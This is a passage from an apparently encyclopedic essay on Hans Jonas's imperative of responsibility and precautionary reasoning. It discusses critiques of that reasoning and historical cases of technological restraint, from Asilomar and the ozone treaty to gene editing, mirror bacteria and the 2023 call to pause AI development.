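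The exception also does not permit risking humanity as a whole. A leader may presume his citizens' consent to a desperate war, but nobody can presume that future people would consent to their own non-existence, or to a life that is no longer human. Jonas held that there is a duty to ensure that humanity exists, so humanity has no right to suicide, even if an individual may perhaps choose to die. He concluded that humanity's existence or essence must never become "a stake in the hazards of action."

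This argument depends heavily on the difference between improvement and rescue, which is often unclear. A faster airliner is an improvement. An antibiotic seems to rescue people from something unbearable, although people lived without antibiotics for thousands of years. In Jonas's own account of farming, a larger harvest begins as an improvement and becomes a necessity once the population has grown, which makes the distinction even harder to draw. He could answer that antibiotics and better crops do not normally put humanity's existence at risk. That is true, but then his argument excludes only ventures that endanger everyone while promising no more than a better life. This narrower argument is quite persuasive.

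### A numerical case

Suppose a society can proceed with a new technology or refrain. If it proceeds, it has a 0.999 probability of gaining 100 units of benefit and a 0.001 probability of losing 10,000. If it refrains, it stays at 0.

The usual way to compare such options is by expected value. Multiply each outcome by its probability and add the results:

0.999 × 100 + 0.001 × (−10,000) = 99.9 − 10 = +89.9

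This is more than 0, so we should proceed if we go by expected value. Under another rule, called maximin, we compare only the worst outcome of each option. The worst outcome of proceeding is −10,000 and the worst outcome of refraining is 0, so by this rule we should refrain, even if the chance of losing were one in a billion.

Jonas put no numbers on his argument, and it is a simplification to treat him as a follower of maximin. If −10,000 stands for the bankruptcy of a large city, his ban does not apply, because the city can recover and humanity is not at stake. If it stands for the end of humanity, he would refuse the bet whatever the probability, and he would also deny that any such number could measure the loss.

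It makes some sense to treat an unrecoverable loss differently, as we can see if the bet is repeated. A society that makes it a thousand times has about a 63 per cent chance of losing at least once. If the society can survive its losses, this hardly matters, because a thousand bets bring an average total gain of 89,900. But if the first loss ends everything, there are no later bets to recover the loss. So a risk that looks negligible for one technology may be intolerable if a society accepts it as a general policy.

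Now let the possible loss be 1,000,000 instead of 10,000:

0.999 × 100 + 0.001 × (−1,000,000) = 99.9 − 1,000 = −900.1

Expected value now also favors refraining, as it does whenever the loss exceeds 99,900. So a person who counts the loss as large enough can be very cautious about catastrophes without any special rule, but her decision will still depend on the odds. If safety engineers cut the chance of losing the million to one in 100,000, the expected value of proceeding returns to about +90, although maximin still forbids it.

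Neither calculation so far has included any danger from refraining. Suppose the climate is warming severely, and the technology would cool the planet by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere. The particles might disrupt the rains that billions of people depend on, but without them the warming might do equal harm. Suppose either disaster has a value of −1,000,000, and the probability of disaster is 0.001 if the society proceeds and 0.002 if it refrains. The expected value of refraining is then −2,000, which is worse than the −900.1 for proceeding.

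| Possible loss from proceeding | Risk in refraining | Expected value: proceed | Expected value: refrain | Expected value favours | Maximin favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | None | +89.9 | 0 | Proceeding | Refraining |
| 1,000,000 | None | −900.1 | 0 | Refraining | Refraining |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 chance of losing 1,000,000 | −900.1 | −2,000 | Proceeding | Neither |

In the last case maximin gives no answer, because the worst outcomes are equal. If refraining carried a one-in-a-billion chance of −1,000,001, a society following maximin would proceed, and so risk a loss almost as bad that is a million times more likely. An absolute ban on staking humanity doesn't help either, since both options break it. It is sensible to choose the option less likely to end in disaster, but that requires at least a rough idea of the probabilities, which Jonas thought people often lacked.

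Tiarsmith thinks we are usually in this position. Even giving up modern technology altogether, which Jonas never proposed, would leave a society unable to deflect an asteroid. He concludes that people have a duty to reduce their uncertainty as far as they can, with longer forecasts and data shared between countries, and to lean towards pessimism about what remains uncertain. He points to American law, which already requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their projects. These studies take time, but builders now finish in a few years what once took generations, and he thinks they can spare some of the years saved.

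### Does precaution forbid everything?

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned this difficulty into a general objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe. A drug regulator who follows such a rule must refuse a new medicine because it might have side effects that no trial has revealed. But refusing it may kill patients it would have cured, and nobody has shown that refusal is safe. The rule therefore forbids both approving the drug and rejecting it. Sunstein thought people fail to notice this because they look at only some of the dangers. They remember vivid accidents, mind a loss more than they welcome an equal gain, and tend to assume that natural things are harmless.

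This is a strong objection to a rule that covers every risk. It is weaker against Jonas's ban, because neither approving nor refusing a medicine normally risks humanity's existence. The ban applies to few decisions, and in many of those only one option carries that risk. When both options carry it, as with the reflecting particles, Sunstein is right that the ban gives no guidance.

The psychological part of Sunstein's criticism is more awkward for Jonas, who advised people to imagine remote disasters vividly. Someone who does this only for the dangers of acting will underestimate the dangers of doing nothing. Jonas's method allows people to correct this by imagining both, though he gave nearly all his attention to the dangers of acting. Although Sunstein criticized precaution, he accepted special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as people also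 consider what the precautions cost. This brings him somewhat close to Jonas, who nevertheless would not have let the cost decide whether to take them.

### Pascal's wager

Some critics see Jonas's rule as a version of an argument by the French philosopher Blaise Pascal (1623–1662). Pascal argued that a person unsure whether God exists should live as a believer. If God exists, the believer gains eternal happiness, and if not, she loses only some earthly pleasures. Any chance of an infinite gain, however small, outweighs a finite cost, so the probability of God's existence does not matter as long as it is above zero.

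Jonas noticed that his rule resembles Pascal's wager, but he thought his version free of Pascal's self-interest, since the person who holds back does so for others. He also pointed out that Pascal's believer gives up something certain for something that may be nothing, whereas his own rule protects a humanity that certainly exists. Both replies make the argument morally better, but they do not fix the way it weighs risks. If the end of humanity counts as an infinite loss, then any story about how an action might cause it, however far-fetched, is enough to forbid the action. Opponents of Pascal have long pointed out that one can also imagine a god who punishes believers. Similarly, one can nearly always invent a story in which holding back dooms humanity, perhaps because the abandoned research would have led to a cure for some future plague. Jonas needs a way to dismiss such stories, but he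 never provided a clear one.

### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner supplied one in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006). He started from a well-known objection to maximin by the economist John Harsanyi, who imagined a New Yorker with a dull job and the offer of a much better one in Chicago. To take it she must fly there, and the plane might crash, so maximin tells her to stay at home. Plainly it is a bad rule for ordinary life. But John Rawls, the American political philosopher, had argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that it can be reasonable under certain conditions. Gardiner took over Rawls's conditions and added the last one in this list:

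- The people deciding have no reliable information about the probabilities.
- They care relatively little about what they might gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they could not accept.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic, so that a merely conceivable disaster does not count.

The numerical case does not meet the first condition because its probabilities are given, so expected value seems the better guide there. Suppose instead that some experts put the chance of losing 10,000 at one in a million and others at one in ten. The expected value of proceeding is about +100 on the first estimate and −910 on the second. If nobody can tell which experts are right, the calculation does not settle whether to proceed, and it becomes reasonable to look at the worst outcome.

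Whether it is reasonable also depends on what the 100 units are. In a rich country they may be a slightly faster journey to work, but in a poor one they may be clean water, which people care about a great deal, so the second condition fails. The condition about realism also has a problem, because calling an outcome realistic already means roughly judging its probability. Gardiner can accept this, since people can often tell that a danger is credible without putting a number on it. A doctor, for example, may take an unfamiliar fever seriously before she knows how many patients die of it.

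Most of Jonas's argument fits these conditions. He claimed that our power to predict has fallen behind our power to act, that we can do without the improvements technology brings, and that the end of humanity is unacceptable. But he did not require the feared outcome to be realistic. He was right that a mere possibility is enough to help us discover our values, but he did not explain how much more support a forecast needs before it should stop anyone from acting. If Gardiner's fourth condition is added, an invented frightening story is no longer enough to invoke Jonas's rule. The rule also becomes less absolute than he wanted, because people can argue about which dangers are credible.

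### When a warning succeeds

Jonas hoped people would believe his warnings and act in time to prove them wrong. According to the summary of his symposium contribution *The Heuristics of Fear*, he hoped to be a "Cassandra in reverse." In Greek legend, Cassandra correctly foretold the fall of Troy, but nobody believed her. Jonas expected little thanks, and the Claremont Review of Books reviewer notes that he thought it would be "the height of injustice" to mock the alarmists afterwards because things had turned out well. The reviewer compares him with his biblical namesake Jonah, who told the people of Nineveh that God would destroy their city. They repented, and the city survived.

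When no disaster follows a warning, the outcome alone does not show whether the warning prevented the disaster or was baseless. In the late 1990s programmers warned that many computers stored the year as two digits and would fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, others that the danger had never been serious. Engineers could point to faults they had found and corrected, but sceptics could point to countries such as Italy, which had prepared late and also had few failures. Judging a past warning requires evidence of this kind, because otherwise anyone who gave a baseless warning could claim to have prevented a disaster.

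The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy made this problem central to *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (roughly "For an enlightened catastrophism", 2002). He took the heuristics of fear from Jonas but disagreed with the usual view that ignorance is the main obstacle to action. He argued that people often know a catastrophe is coming but do not believe what they know. They regard it as one possibility among many and assume somebody will prevent it, but once it happens, it seems to have been inevitable.

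Dupuy's remedy was to think of the catastrophe as already fixed in the future and work back from it to what we should do now. He compared this with French economic planning after the Second World War. The planners published a picture of the future that was attractive and believable enough for firms to invest as if it were true, and those investments helped make it true. A picture of disaster must instead lead people to prevent what it shows. But if they prevent it, the picture turns out to be false, and people who foresee their own success have no reason to be afraid.

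Dupuy avoided this contradiction by leaving the catastrophe in the future, with a small weight that no precaution removes. He took nuclear deterrence as his model, arguing that the two superpowers were careful more because they knew an accident could always start a war than because of deliberate threats, which neither could quite believe the other would carry out. He thought people should act as though they were fated to suffer the disaster unless they kept avoiding it.

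Dupuy's proposal is sensible as advice about belief. A town that assumes a flood will come maintains its walls better than one that treats a flood as a remote chance. The metaphysics is harder to accept, because someone who really thought the future fixed would have no reason to build walls. Dupuy distinguished two ways of thinking about time to answer this objection, but the advice does not seem to need that distinction. It can rest on the simpler point that a danger can remain real after many years of successful prevention, so quiet years are no reason to stop. The proposal also does not help anyone choose between two catastrophes, so it does not resolve Sunstein's hardest cases.

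### Did Jonas found the precautionary principle?

Many writers credit Jonas with originating the precautionary principle, or come close to doing so. Chacón Aguirre lists "precautionary principle" among the terms that entered public debate through Jonas's 1979 book. Dinneen says it is generally accepted that Jonas laid the principle's theoretical foundation, but adds that Jonas never mentions the principle.

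The dates count against the stronger claim. In 1974, West Germany's Federal Immission Control Act, a law on air pollution and noise, required operators of industrial plants to take precautions against harmful effects. In 1976, the federal government stated the general idea in a report on the environment, which said that good policy does more than ward off immediate dangers and repair damage. The Germans called this the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, usually translated as "precautionary principle", from a word for care taken in advance. Jonas published *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* in 1979. He had given his Los Angeles lecture in 1972, but in English and to scholars of religion, so it is an unlikely source for a German pollution law.

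Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, finds that Jonas never used the word *Vorsorgeprinzip* (precautionary principle) and wrote instead of *Vorsicht* (caution). Guillaume sees a kinship between the two ideas, since both require care before harm occurs, but also large differences. The precautionary principle is a rule for managing risks, and officials are supposed to revise their measures as scientists learn more. Jonas thought some of the uncertainty would never go away, and he described an unconditional duty.

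The best-known international version of the precautionary principle is far less strict than Jonas's rule. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the United Nations conference on the environment in 1992, says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to prevent environmental degradation. It does not forbid any technology, and it lets governments consider whether protection is worth the price. Jonas would not have allowed them to weigh the price where humanity's existence was at stake.

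Jonas gave people who already held the precautionary principle a deeper reason to care about it, but he did not originate it. Guillaume thinks the legal version is too weak for the dangers it is meant to address, because economic considerations keep moderating it. He also admits that Jonas never worked out how a democracy could put his stricter rule into practice. The Rio text at least specifies that states should apply the precautionary approach "according to their capabilities", though each government decides for itself what those are.

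## Who can hold a technology back, and has it been done?

Jonas thought only political power could hold a technology back, and he doubted that democracies would use that power in time. Since the 1970s, scientists and governments have restrained several dangerous technologies, and democratic countries usually took the lead. But most of them gave up something they could do without, so these cases are weaker evidence about whether technologies that states or companies badly want can be restrained.

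### Why the future has no vote

In the 1972 lecture, Jonas argued that representative government could not meet the new duty by its normal methods. Officials answer to people who can vote, protest or sue, and future people can do none of these things. "The non-existent has no lobby, and the unborn are powerless," he said. He asked what force could represent the future in the present, but put the question aside because he thought people first had to know what values such a force should serve.

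Private individuals cannot hold a technology back on their own. If a chemist refuses to work on a weapon, the ministry can hire another. Jonas returned to this point in his 1987 acceptance speech for the Peace Prize of the German Book Trade, published with the philosopher Robert Spaemann's tribute, *Laudatio* (Spaemann, 1987). He said that technological power is collective, so only a collective power, and ultimately a political one, can tame it. In a democracy that power comes from majorities, and he did not expect them to give up present comforts voluntarily for distant strangers.

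### What Jonas saw in communism

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas asked whether liberal capitalism or communism was more likely to impose restraint. According to Dinneen, he assumed in making this comparison that humanity was already in an "apocalyptic situation", heading for catastrophe if it did not change course.

In theory, communism had several advantages. A government with total power can order unpopular measures without consent. Marxism also taught frugality and had persuaded people to make sacrifices for a cause, whereas capitalist firms need customers who keep buying. Jonas thought people would accept hardship more readily if their neighbours shared it, which favoured a society committed to equality. The liberal state, as he described it, protects people's safety and otherwise leaves them alone, so its citizens hear far more about their rights than their duties. He wrote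 that the situation might call for a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights."

Jonas was less impressed by actual communist states. Their governments wanted growth as much as any capitalist did, and Marxists had long come close to worshipping technology. He also rejected the Marxist promise of future abundance, which he thought the earth could not support, and saw a use for a Marxism that kept its discipline without that promise.

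People usually want to hear that their sacrifices will lead to something better. Jonas wondered whether leaders might have to present austerity as the road to a finer society, and so act on fear "under the mask of the principle of hope." He compared this to the noble lie in Plato's *Republic*, a myth that rulers tell so that citizens will accept their places in the city. Where a government could not achieve equality, he wrote, it should at least appear to have done so. He was uneasy about this and said it would be better to hope that "the grim truth can also inspire."

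Communism collapsed in Eastern Europe ten years after the book appeared, and people could then see how badly its governments had treated the land, air and water. Jonas (1994) admitted his surprise in *Responsabilidad y perplejidad*, an interview the French journal *Esprit* published after his death. He had expected planners to spare nature by holding down consumption, but they had polluted more than the capitalists. He said he still did not really understand why. When the interviewer credited him with bringing communism's advantages to light, he replied that he had only weighed them.

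The powers that Jonas had counted as advantages seem to be part of the explanation. The East German state owned the power stations and chemical works, set their production targets and enforced the pollution laws against them, so it had good reason to overlook violations. Residents could not sue the state over poisoned air or vote the government out. In 1982, the government made environmental data secret. Rulers who can ignore people's present wishes can also ignore the problems they notice, and such secrecy makes it very hard for even a well-meaning government to be well informed.

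Jonas was still not optimistic about democracy after the collapse. In the interview he said that voters care more about their jobs over the next few years than about the planet, and that the victory of the market economy did not show it could solve the environmental problems it had made worse. The interviewer suggested that a freely reached agreement would be the best basis for protecting nature. Jonas called this an excellent argument but said the agreement would have to be global, and that rich and poor countries might never reach it. He thought it might even have to cover how many children people were allowed to have. When asked what would work better than democracy, he said he had no idea, and that an honest philosopher should admit to being perplexed.

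### Did he recommend dictatorship?

The historian Richard Wolin complained in *Heidegger's Children* (2001) that readers had ignored the political chapters of Jonas's book. Chacón Aguirre cites him for the charge that these chapters point towards "ecological dictatorship". Kerry Whiteside, a political theorist, argued in *Precautionary Politics* (2006) that Jonas's reasoning leads to authoritarianism, because if most people cannot follow the science and will not limit themselves, those who understand it must limit them. Whiteside also thought Jonas had compared real democracies with an ideal communist state. Jokubaitis concludes in *Hanso Jonaso atsakingos politikos vizija technologinėje civilizacijoje* (2021) that Jonas's ethics leads to total government control and is incompatible with liberal democracy. He adds that a total technocratic government could dehumanise the humanity it was meant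 to protect.

Dinneen reports a different objection from Marianna Gensabella Furnari. She finds the noble lie self-contradictory, because responsibility has to come from freedom and a deceived population is not acting freely. This is a serious problem for Jonas in particular, because he wanted above all to preserve the capacity for responsibility. A government that kept humanity alive by managing its beliefs for centuries might violate his own imperative.

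Dinneen defends Jonas by arguing that he was applying the heuristics of fear to politics, describing a tyranny so that readers would dread it and cut back while they could still choose to. Dinneen also answers Whiteside by pointing to the section in which Jonas examined existing communist states. Jonas defended himself in much the same way in his 1987 speech. He had once written of the "spectre of tyranny", and people had read the warning as a recommendation. He said he meant that an extreme emergency leaves no time for democracy's slow procedures, so people must not let matters go that far.

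That is probably a fair account of what Jonas intended. The passage about lying supports it, because a writer who wanted governments to deceive the public would hardly announce it in a book. But someone who warns that tyranny will become necessary is also saying that it would then be justified. Jonas wanted restraint "freely if possible, compelled if necessary," and he never explained who would decide when compulsion was necessary. He also assumed that the emergency was more or less upon us, so a ruler who agreed could claim the right to compel people today.

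By 1987 Jonas had a more democratic proposal, which he credited to people who knew more law than he did. A constitution could remove new technologies with grave and possibly irreversible effects from market control. Each would be forbidden unless the legislature expressly allowed it, after a long moratorium and by more than a simple majority. In the tribute, Spaemann asked for the burden of proof to be reversed, as in strong versions of the precautionary principle, where the damage to life would be vast and irreversible.

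Jonas admitted that this would only work for new technologies. Harm already under way came from consumers' ordinary habits, and he did not know how to change those without causing mass unemployment. He placed some hope in small disasters, saying that the Chernobyl accident and the dying German forests had done more than all the preaching. He insisted that rich countries should make the sacrifices, since it would be obscene to lecture hungry people about the distant future.

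### Scientists who stopped their own experiments

A group of biologists had tried a moratorium years before Jonas recommended one. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment.

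In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could multiply inside bacteria. By Berg's later account, they all complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The riskier ones required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. In 1976, the American National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into binding rules for the scientists it funded. It relaxed the rules over the following years as the dangers came to look much smaller.

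The general pause lasted about seven months, although some experiments remained off limits for longer. It had drawbacks. In 1978 a Harvard group trying to clone the human insulin gene had to take its materials to a military laboratory at Porton Down, in England, to find a secure enough room. The company Genentech built the gene chemically, which the rules restricted less, and succeeded first. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to regard the episode as a mistake.

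Asilomar shows that a profession can stop its own work before anyone has been hurt. But the conditions were unusually good. Only a few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew one another, and most depended on public money. The scientists also expected to do the postponed experiments soon. Critics objected that the scientists had decided a public question among themselves and had left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda.

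### A weapon that one side kept making

In November 1969, President Nixon ended the American programme to make biological weapons. His advisers thought the weapons were unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. They also saw that germs were a cheap way to kill many people, so the United States would be safer if nobody developed them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons. More than 180 states have joined, but the treaty does not provide for routine inspections.

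The Soviet Union, one of the three states responsible for looking after the convention, broke the ban almost from the start. Around the time the treaty took effect, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on plague, anthrax and smallpox. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe the programme in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), and estimates of its staff run to tens of thousands. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat until 1992, when President Yeltsin acknowledged the truth.

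So of the two rivals, the convention held back only the United States, which had already decided to stop. Soviet leaders seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating as well, and without inspections nobody could prove otherwise. This fits the idea that rivals can restrain themselves only if each can check on the other. The treaty still strengthened the view that these weapons are shameful, and even the Soviet government felt obliged to hide what it was doing. The case is also a problem for the view that autocracies are better at restraint, since Soviet secrecy made the breach possible.

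### The ozone treaty

The most successful case is the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Governments signed the treaty, the Montreal Protocol, in September 1987, a few weeks before Jonas gave his Peace Prize speech.

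The protocol first required rich countries to halve their production of CFCs, and later amendments ended almost all of it by 1996. Poorer countries had extra time and a fund to help them pay for substitutes. Members also had to restrict trade in CFCs with non-members, so no country could hope to take over the market by refusing to join. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the treaty, and production of the chemicals it covers has fallen by about 99 per cent. In 2022, United Nations scientists expected the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

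Jonas would have liked much about the Montreal Protocol. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, stresses in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that governments signed it before scientists had established what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. They acted on a credible forecast of serious harm, and elected governments led the way. The hole was also the kind of shock Jonas had pinned his hopes on.

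However, nobody had to give up refrigerators. DuPont, the largest producer, was developing substitutes and preferred a worldwide rule to an American one that its foreign competitors could ignore. The American government estimated that the health benefits would far exceed the costs. From those estimates Sunstein, comparing the treaty with the later Kyoto agreement on climate, concluded that the cuts were worth making for the United States even if no other country had joined. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down too.

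People can also detect violations of the Montreal Protocol from a distance by measuring gases in the air, whereas an anthrax factory leaves no such trace unless something goes wrong. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government took action against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

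### Edited children and mirror bacteria

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by disabling the gene CCR5. Any unintended changes could pass to their descendants, and doctors already had safer ways to protect a child from an infected father. Chinese guidelines prohibited the experiment but carried no serious penalty. A court sent him to prison for three years for practising medicine illegally, and China later made the implantation of edited embryos a crime.

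In 2019, a group of scientists, including some inventors of the editing technique, called for a worldwide moratorium on starting pregnancies with edited embryos. No treaty followed, but many countries already had laws. Françoise Baylis and colleagues (2020) found rules on the subject in 96 countries. Seventy-five countries prohibited such pregnancies, a few with exceptions, and none expressly allowed them. A Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but he held back when his government called it premature. Apart from a third child from He's experiment, nobody publicly reported another such birth in the next seven years.

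This restraint has so far required little sacrifice. Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so only a few families need editing to have a healthy child of their own. The pressure to allow editing will grow if it becomes safe and parents begin to want it for taller or cleverer children. In 2025 an American company called Preventive said it had raised nearly $30 million to find out whether doctors could edit embryos safely.

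The warnings about mirror life came much earlier in a technology's development. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same ones, such as left-handed amino acids. In principle, biologists could build a mirror bacterium from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that viruses which attack ordinary bacteria could not infect it. It might therefore spread largely unchecked through people, animals and crops. They asked researchers not to build one without strong evidence that it would be safe, and funders not to pay for such work. Some of them, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that goal.

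They thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so they may have avoided the usual problem of recognising a danger only after people depend on its source. But for now, a scientist who complies gives up only a distant project. It is harder to decide where to stop research that leads towards a mirror bacterium. Mirror-image molecules could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and a mirror ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins, would make them easier to produce. But that ribosome would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror cell.

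### Did anyone give up something they badly wanted?

Other researchers have looked more widely for cases of restraint. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has collected "resisted technological temptations", technologies that people had strong reasons to pursue but held back from. Its founder, Katja Grace, listed many candidates in "Let's think about slowing down AI" (2022), including human cloning, gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a wild species) and artificially cooling the climate. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, argued in "Paths Untaken" (2022) that people underestimate how common technological restraint has been, because they notice the weapons that armies used and seldom hear about the ones that governments abandoned at the planning stage.

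These lists refute the claim that people always build whatever they can, since one good counterexample is enough. But we cannot use them to estimate how often restraint succeeds, because someone who searches for technologies that people resisted will find the successes and miss the failed attempts. To calculate a success rate, we would have to count every serious attempt, and many left little trace. As Maas's point shows, the lists can also miss successes, because an idea that engineers dropped early may never enter the history books.

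The reasons for holding back matter as well. An army that drops a weapon because it works badly has resisted little temptation. Nixon's decision was partly of this kind, and firms had much less reason to keep using CFCs once they had substitutes. People may therefore hold back mainly when they have little reason to continue, and Jonas could accept all of these cases without changing his view of technologies that confer great wealth or power.

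Nuclear weapons are a better test, because many governments have wanted them. The political scientist Philipp Bleek counts about thirty countries that at least explored building them, and only ten did. South Africa built six and dismantled them. Some governments stopped because an ally promised to defend them, others because an ally threatened to withdraw its support. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also brought in international inspectors. Governments were able to resist a strong temptation, but usually because somebody changed what they stood to gain or lose. The strongest powers, however, built tens of thousands of warheads and then worked hard to keep other countries from building their own.

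Grace's examples also include restraint that probably did harm. From 1979 to 2006, American regulations kept material from group A streptococcus out of vaccines because an early trial had raised fears of rheumatic fever. The bacterium kills about half a million people a year worldwide. The rule may have been reasonable when officials wrote it, but it stayed in force long after researchers had better ways to test the danger. The people a vaccine might have helped did not know who they were, so they had no lobby either.

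### Officials who speak for the unborn

Several countries have tried to give future people a representative. Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001, and its head, the retired judge Shlomo Shoham, could examine bills and demand time to prepare an opinion on them. Near the end of a session, a delay could kill a bill. Members of parliament came to resent the interference, and when his term ended in 2006 they did not replace him. Hungary appointed a commissioner in 2008 who could investigate officials and ask for harmful projects to stop. A new government merged the office into the general ombudsman's from 2012 and reduced its powers. Both cases confirm Jonas's fear in a way, because a representative of the future who obstructs present politicians also depends on them for the office.

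The Welsh commissioner has lasted longer. Under the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, public bodies must consider the long-term effects of what they do, and an independent commissioner advises them and reviews their conduct. A body that rejects one of the commissioner's formal recommendations must publish its reasons. The commissioner cannot veto anything, which may help explain why the office has survived.

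Supporters often cite the £1 billion-plus motorway that the Welsh government planned to build around Newport. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, campaigned against it, and in 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it although a planning inspector had recommended going ahead. Drakeford gave the cost as a reason, but said he would have refused the road anyway because of the environmental damage. It is hard to know how much the Act contributed, because there is no similar Welsh decision made without a commissioner to compare it with. The Act has been weaker in court. When campaigners used it to challenge a school closure, a High Court judge called its duty "deliberately vague, general and aspirational" and refused to let the case proceed.

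German judges went further in 2021, when the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law was partly unconstitutional because it lacked sufficient provisions for cutting emissions after 2030. The court reasoned that if Germans used up most of their permissible emissions by then, later cuts would have to be so severe that they would restrict the freedom of the complainants, many of whom were young. It found no violation of a right to a future in accordance with human dignity, although Chacón Aguirre presents the ruling as a defence of that right. Parliament responded within months by moving the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045, but the people the court protected were already alive and could sue.

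Some experimental evidence also suggests that a representative can change a decision. In a study by Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues (2017), Japanese participants in groups of three chose between keeping more money for themselves and leaving more for the groups that would come after them. Of the ordinary groups, 28 per cent took the option that favoured their successors. When the researchers asked one of the three members to speak for the later groups, 60 per cent did. The Japanese town of Yahaba has used a similar method in its planning, asking some residents to argue as if they were living in 2060. The groups in the experiment, though, were dividing small sums and did not have to consider what a rival town or country would do.

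## How have writers on AI governance used Jonas?

Writers on AI have mostly taken from Jonas his imperative of responsibility, his rule that bad forecasts take priority over good ones, and his idea that responsibility is care for what lies in one's power. They use his account of momentum less often, although the race between AI companies looks much like what he described. His work on machines has influenced the philosophy of biology and mind more than AI governance, even though it bears directly on what AI systems are.

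### A torpedo has no purpose of its own

In 1953 Jonas published a critique of cybernetics, the study of systems that control themselves by feedback, and reprinted it in *The Phenomenon of Life*. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and two colleagues had argued in 1943 that a machine behaves purposefully if it uses feedback to correct its course towards a goal. A homing torpedo does this when it detects how far off course it is from the target ship and steers to reduce the error. On this definition, the torpedo has a purpose in the same sense as a cat chasing a mouse.

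Jonas objected that serving a purpose is different from having one. A torpedo serves the navy's purpose of sinking a ship, but it makes no difference to the torpedo whether it hits. A cat chasing a mouse also connects sensing to movement, but its hunger drives the whole process. Failure matters to an animal because it soon dies if its metabolism stops, while a machine switched off at night is still there in the morning.

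Jonas was right that correcting an error is not the same as caring about the result, but it is less clear that only a metabolism can give something a stake in what happens. In *Naturalized Teleology*, Sachs (2023) agrees with Jonas that cybernetics failed to explain purpose. But where Jonas relied on our own experience of being alive, Sachs thinks that later scientific work on how organisms are organised does explain purpose. If Sachs is right, purpose depends on a kind of organisation that scientists can describe and engineers might one day build, a possibility that Jonas's argument leaves open.

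Jonas wrote about computers in *Seventeenth Century and After*, his essay on the scientific and technological revolution. He divided modern technology into mechanical, chemical, electrical and electronic stages. The first machines made familiar goods, chiefly cloth, in a new way. Earlier inventors had worked towards things people already wanted, but with chemistry and electricity a discovery could come first and lead people to new goals. Electronics went furthest, since it met needs for information and control that industrial civilisation had created. Jonas remarked that computers would have stood idle a hundred years earlier, and that his contemporaries could no longer do without them. He concluded that "technology is stronger than politics."

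According to the *Philosophy of Technology* notes, Jonas used some of the same wording about electronics in his 1979 article, before turning to genetic engineering, which troubled him more. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* he also criticised the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch, who hoped that machines would free people for a life of active leisure. Jonas doubted that hobbies could replace work, because an activity loses its seriousness when nothing depends on it. This is probably his most direct contribution to current arguments about AI and jobs, but it concerns what people would lose rather than machines acting on their own.

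### A race described without Jonas

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter described the laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race." The Brazilian philosopher Fernando Monegalha Henriques reports in *Entre a destruição e a redenção* (2025) that more than 30,000 people had signed it by mid-June.

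Henriques draws on Jonas elsewhere in the article, but he explains the race with newspaper columns by the American journalist Ezra Klein. Klein wrote that if one company or country slows down, another will speed up. In 1979, Jonas had said much the same about competition. Klein added that fatalism leads to inevitability, which people then use to justify going faster. That warning fairly applies to Jonas's own language, because an executive who believes that technology is stronger than politics has an excuse for not asking politicians to act.

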